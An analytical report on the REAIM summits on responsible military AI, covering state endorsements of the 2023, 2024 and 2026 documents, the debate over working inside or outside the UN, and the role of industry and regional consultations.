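Governments at the consultations disagreed about where to negotiate rules on military AI and whether new rules were needed. According to Afina's 2024 report, some wanted a treaty covering all military AI. Others preferred to deal first with lethal autonomous weapons, which states have discussed for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Some wanted to pursue both together, and some thought existing international law was enough.

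Some favoured the CCW, but others objected that too few states belong to it and that autonomous weapons are only part of the problem. These positions come from all five regions.

### Inside or outside the United Nations

Much of the dispute stems from differences in procedure. In the General Assembly, every member state has a vote and knows the rules in advance. At a REAIM summit, the host sends the invitations, drafts the closing document and decides how to handle comments on it. Other governments can then endorse the text or decline to.

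The states that wanted formal talks kept in the UN valued its inclusiveness and its clear rules. Their practical reason was that a government with few diplomats and little money cannot take a useful part in two sets of talks. Some also worried that texts drafted elsewhere would shape their national positions and international commitments. The argument about inclusiveness has some force in Asia and the Pacific, because the Pacific island states and the four ASEAN members missing from the Singapore meeting all have seats in the General Assembly.

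Supporters of REAIM liked its informality and the chance to meet companies and researchers. Some participants in 2025 felt that international discussions had neglected defence officials, and a few thought certain topics too sensitive to discuss with anyone else. Ng called REAIM a "timely and needed platform to decide on a consensus" in the Seoul speech published by Singapore's Ministry of Defence (2024). The Government of the Netherlands, in the views it sent to the UN in 2025, described REAIM more modestly as an "incubator" for ideas and good practices. A forum for developing ideas can coexist with UN negotiations more easily than one where governments make decisions.

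Some participants in 2025 wanted REAIM to become what Afina called an "implementation accelerator" and to leave room for the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The governments that endorsed the 2026 summit document moved in this direction, describing REAIM as a place to "incubate and nurture ideas" that complement other initiatives.

This is probably the most workable arrangement, because a guide to testing software depends more on engineering expertise than on the participation of 193 delegations. But it will be hard to keep guidance separate from rules. A guide that sets out what a proper legal review includes is already close to a rule, and governments that stayed away from REAIM would have had no part in writing it.

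### How far to involve companies

In 2024, governments broadly agreed that they should talk to industry but disagreed about whether companies belonged in formal talks. Some regarded rule-making as a sovereign matter for states, with companies, universities and civil society helping to carry out the rules. Others thought outside contributions were essential and wanted them built into the formal process. Several suggested the UN's discussions on cybersecurity as a compromise, since companies can offer expertise there while states make the decisions. Views differed within regions as well as between them.

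Companies know which requirements engineers can meet. Without their advice, diplomats might agree that every system must explain its outputs before finding out whether anyone can build such a system. But companies also have products to sell, and an official at the Seoul summit could hear a company's advice on regulation and its sales pitch on the same day. Korean firms demonstrated military AI in the hotel lobby and promoted their technology to visitors, according to the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024).

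By 2025 participants in every region thought companies' design choices had a decisive influence on military AI. Many worried about national sovereignty and doubted that engagement with industry was working. Their proposals included a permanent network of technology companies, defence contractors, intermediaries and smaller firms to help write guiding principles. The 2026 document calls REAIM "State-led" and gives companies no formal role in negotiations, but it asks future hosts to work with industry on practical guidance.

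### The three summit documents

The first document, the Call to Action of REAIM (2023), consists mostly of general acknowledgements. Its supporters accepted that they could not foresee all the consequences of military AI and pledged to keep humans responsible for decisions. They also recognised that armed forces may fall behind if they adopt AI too late, but may cause accidental harm if they adopt it too early, without enough testing. States were to develop national strategies, and companies were to share good practices as far as security and trade secrets allowed. According to *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, human rights experts and academics complained that the text did not address AI-guided drones.

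The 2024 Blueprint for Action, in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, sets out principles that cover a system's entire life cycle and centre on compliance with international law, especially humanitarian law. The South Korean ministry's summary adds human accountability, reliability, appropriate human involvement and better explanations of what AI systems do. Some Latin American and Caribbean states disliked the Blueprint's reference to nuclear weapons because they feared it could make such weapons seem legitimate.

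REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026) is the most practical of the three. It recommends legal reviews, training before operational use, audit trails, and tests that link each system to the uses for which it has passed. It encourages governments to appoint a senior coordinator, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". It also proposes that countries exchange legal-review methods, arrange visits to facilities, and set up ways to communicate in a crisis. Finally, it warns that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence might develop faster than the methods for testing it.

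Many of these recommendations are worded so that governments can decline to act. Governments should "consider" risk assessments and explore visits "where feasible". None of the recommendations mentions nuclear weapons, although some participants in 2025 had wanted REAIM to do more on them.

### Which governments endorsed them

Sources differ on how many countries supported the Call to Action. Ng put the number at 57, the Dutch submission to the UN gives the Netherlands and 57 others, and Reuters reported more than 60. Other countries could join later, which may explain some of the difference. In 2024 more than 90 states sent representatives to the ministerial round table in Seoul, and 61 supported the Blueprint. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 supporters of Pathways to Action.

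The table covers the fifteen states at the Singapore meeting. The last column follows the Spanish ministry's list, which is undated and may grow. In the other two columns, a dash means the state's choice is unconfirmed, not that it refused. Hosts count as supporters of their own summit's document.

| State | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint, 2024 | Pathways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes (co-host) | Yes (host) | Yes |
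| Netherlands | Yes (host) | Yes (co-host) | Yes |
| Singapore | – | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines | – | – | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Not listed |
| India | – | No | Not listed |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Mongolia, New Zealand, Thailand, Viet Nam | – | – | Not listed |

Seven of the fifteen are on the 2026 list, and six of those seven are from the region. Only two of ASEAN's members, the Philippines and Singapore, endorsed the text. Malaysia did not, although it had initiated ASEAN's statement on military AI a year earlier. Of the three nuclear-armed states that went to Singapore, only Pakistan signed. The United States, which had supported the Call to Action, did not sign either.

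None of the eight absent governments is known to have publicly explained its decision. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) suggests that China stayed out in 2024 "likely for strategic reasons". It reports that India attended the summit and chose not to sign, but gives no motive.

China's preference for the UN cannot fully explain the change, because China had already recommended working through the UN in 2023, according to Reuters, and it signed the Call to Action anyway. The Blueprint's reference to nuclear weapons may also have been an obstacle, but the 2026 text has no such reference and China is not on its list either. China may have objected to the more detailed commitments or to the growing role of the summits, but the public record does not establish the reason.

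### Whether the consultations made a difference

Afina reports that South Korea, as host, built the views from the 2024 consultations into the Blueprint. The 2026 report gives compliance with the law and safeguards against malfunctions and unintended consequences as examples. These are weak evidence that the consultations shaped the Blueprint, because the Call to Action already covered international law and safeguards a year before the first consultation.

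A better test is to look for a subject that governments raised at the meetings but that the 2023 Call to Action does not mention. Non-state armed groups are one such subject. They came up at all five consultations in 2024, and African participants later welcomed the summit documents' attention to them. But so many governments were worried about the subject that South Korea might have added it without being asked.

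The sea would be the obvious equivalent for Asia, but Pathways to Action does not mention it. Several of its other proposals match ideas from the 2025 round, including national coordinators, incident reporting and regional centres of excellence. Participants also asked for a long-term strategy for REAIM and a permanent contact point, but got neither. The matches do not show who influenced whom, and nothing links a particular paragraph to Seoul.

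Participants also credited REAIM with informing national strategies and legal reviews. The clearest case in Afina's report is Africa, where many strategies appeared in 2024 and 2025. But African governments had also been waiting for the African Union's continental AI strategy, which ministers adopted on 17 June 2024, eleven days after the Nairobi consultation. The African Union's strategy could have led to much of the same activity. Afina mentions ASEAN's statement as a regional development in the Asia-Pacific but does not claim that REAIM led to it.

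A regional meeting could do little about most of the reasons participants gave for not endorsing a document. Some had no national policy on military AI and did not want to commit before they had one. A few saw the Blueprint's text only at the summit, though others had commented on a draft online. Several ministries might have to approve an endorsement, and organisers sometimes made this harder by inviting two ministries of the same government separately. Officials changed jobs, and their successors had no record of what had happened before.

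A number of participants also objected to the initiative itself, which they saw as Western-led, and suspected double standards. The 2026 list will do little to change that impression, since 28 of its 45 states are European, not counting Türkiye, Armenia and Georgia. Some participants thought earlier documents had not sufficiently addressed the gap between countries that can develop AI and those that cannot. Pathways to Action recognises "existing asymmetries" in a paragraph on helping developing countries.

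Afina ties none of these reasons to the Asia-Pacific. The lack of a national policy could be keeping some governments there from signing, but having one does not guarantee that a government will sign. The AI strategies of India, the Philippines and Viet Nam all came up in the 2025 round, but only the Philippines among them endorsed the 2026 text.

Many states that did not endorse the Blueprint kept coming to the consultations, which Afina takes as a sign that they still wanted to engage. That is a fair reading, but attending requires little of a government, and one that distrusts a process also has reason to watch it. China's and India's attendance in Seoul is unconfirmed, so nobody can check whether the reading applies to them.

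No state from South, Southeast or East Asia or the Pacific that missed the Singapore meeting is on the 2026 list, while six of the fourteen regional governments that attended are. The meeting may not explain this difference, because the hosts chose whom to invite, and governments already interested in the subject were more likely to accept. Two of the six, South Korea and Singapore, were hosts. Two years and another summit also passed between Singapore and A Coruña, and alliances, elections or a new national policy could have affected the decision.

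The order of events doesn't show that the consultations changed a government's mind. China endorsed one document before the Singapore meeting and declined to endorse the next one after it, which by the same reasoning would mean that the consultation put China off. Showing a change of mind would require evidence of the government's earlier position or an official's account of why it changed, and neither is available for any of the fifteen governments.

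### A permanent series of regional meetings

Four months after the Seoul summit, RSIS (2025) raised the possibility of making the regional consultations permanent. The summit's five co-hosts (Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom) could share responsibility for working groups that would operate alongside the consultations. Governments that had endorsed the Blueprint could also pay to expand the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that the Netherlands set up after the first summit.

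Regular meetings would address some of the complaints from 2025, when participants wanted more contact between summits and a way to pass knowledge on to new officials. A fixed calendar would also have allowed another Asia-Pacific meeting before the delayed third summit.

The states that prefer the UN would probably see a permanent series as the duplication they had warned about. It would also add work for governments that have only one or two officials covering the subject. If the Blueprint's supporters paid for the work, China and India would be joining a process that other governments financed and probably directed, which is unlikely to make it seem less Western-led.

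Participants in 2025 suggested that a neutral UN body coordinate regional training, working closely with regional organisations. Such a body could perhaps also host the consultations and invite every state in a region. That would address the objection that invitations are selective, but officials might speak less freely. In A Coruña, governments encouraged regional seminars and tabletop exercises but did not set up a schedule or a secretariat for them.

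### The UN process in late 2026

The two forums are less opposed than the debate suggests, because the Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, also put forward the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI in 2024. The Government of the Netherlands' *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024) presents the resolution as a result of the Call to Action and says it lays the foundation for norms "that countries must follow". That somewhat overstates the resolution's force, since General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations.

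The first resolution, 79/239, led to the Secretary-General's report on states' views. The second, 80/58, adopted in 2025, provided for informal exchanges in 2026. States can discuss military AI in these exchanges but have no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Autonomous weapons remain a separate subject under the CCW, and participants in the 2025 consultations disagreed about how closely to connect them to the broader discussions of military AI. Some wanted the links made clear, while others feared that the discussions would become confused.

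The Secretary-General has recommended a permanent dialogue on military AI, open to all states. The Global Commission wants one too, according to HCSS, a research centre in The Hague. The commission would also prohibit AI from selecting and attacking targets autonomously, and it calls for a binding agreement to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. UN talks on military AI took place in Geneva in June 2026, but by early December no decision to make the dialogue permanent had been reported.
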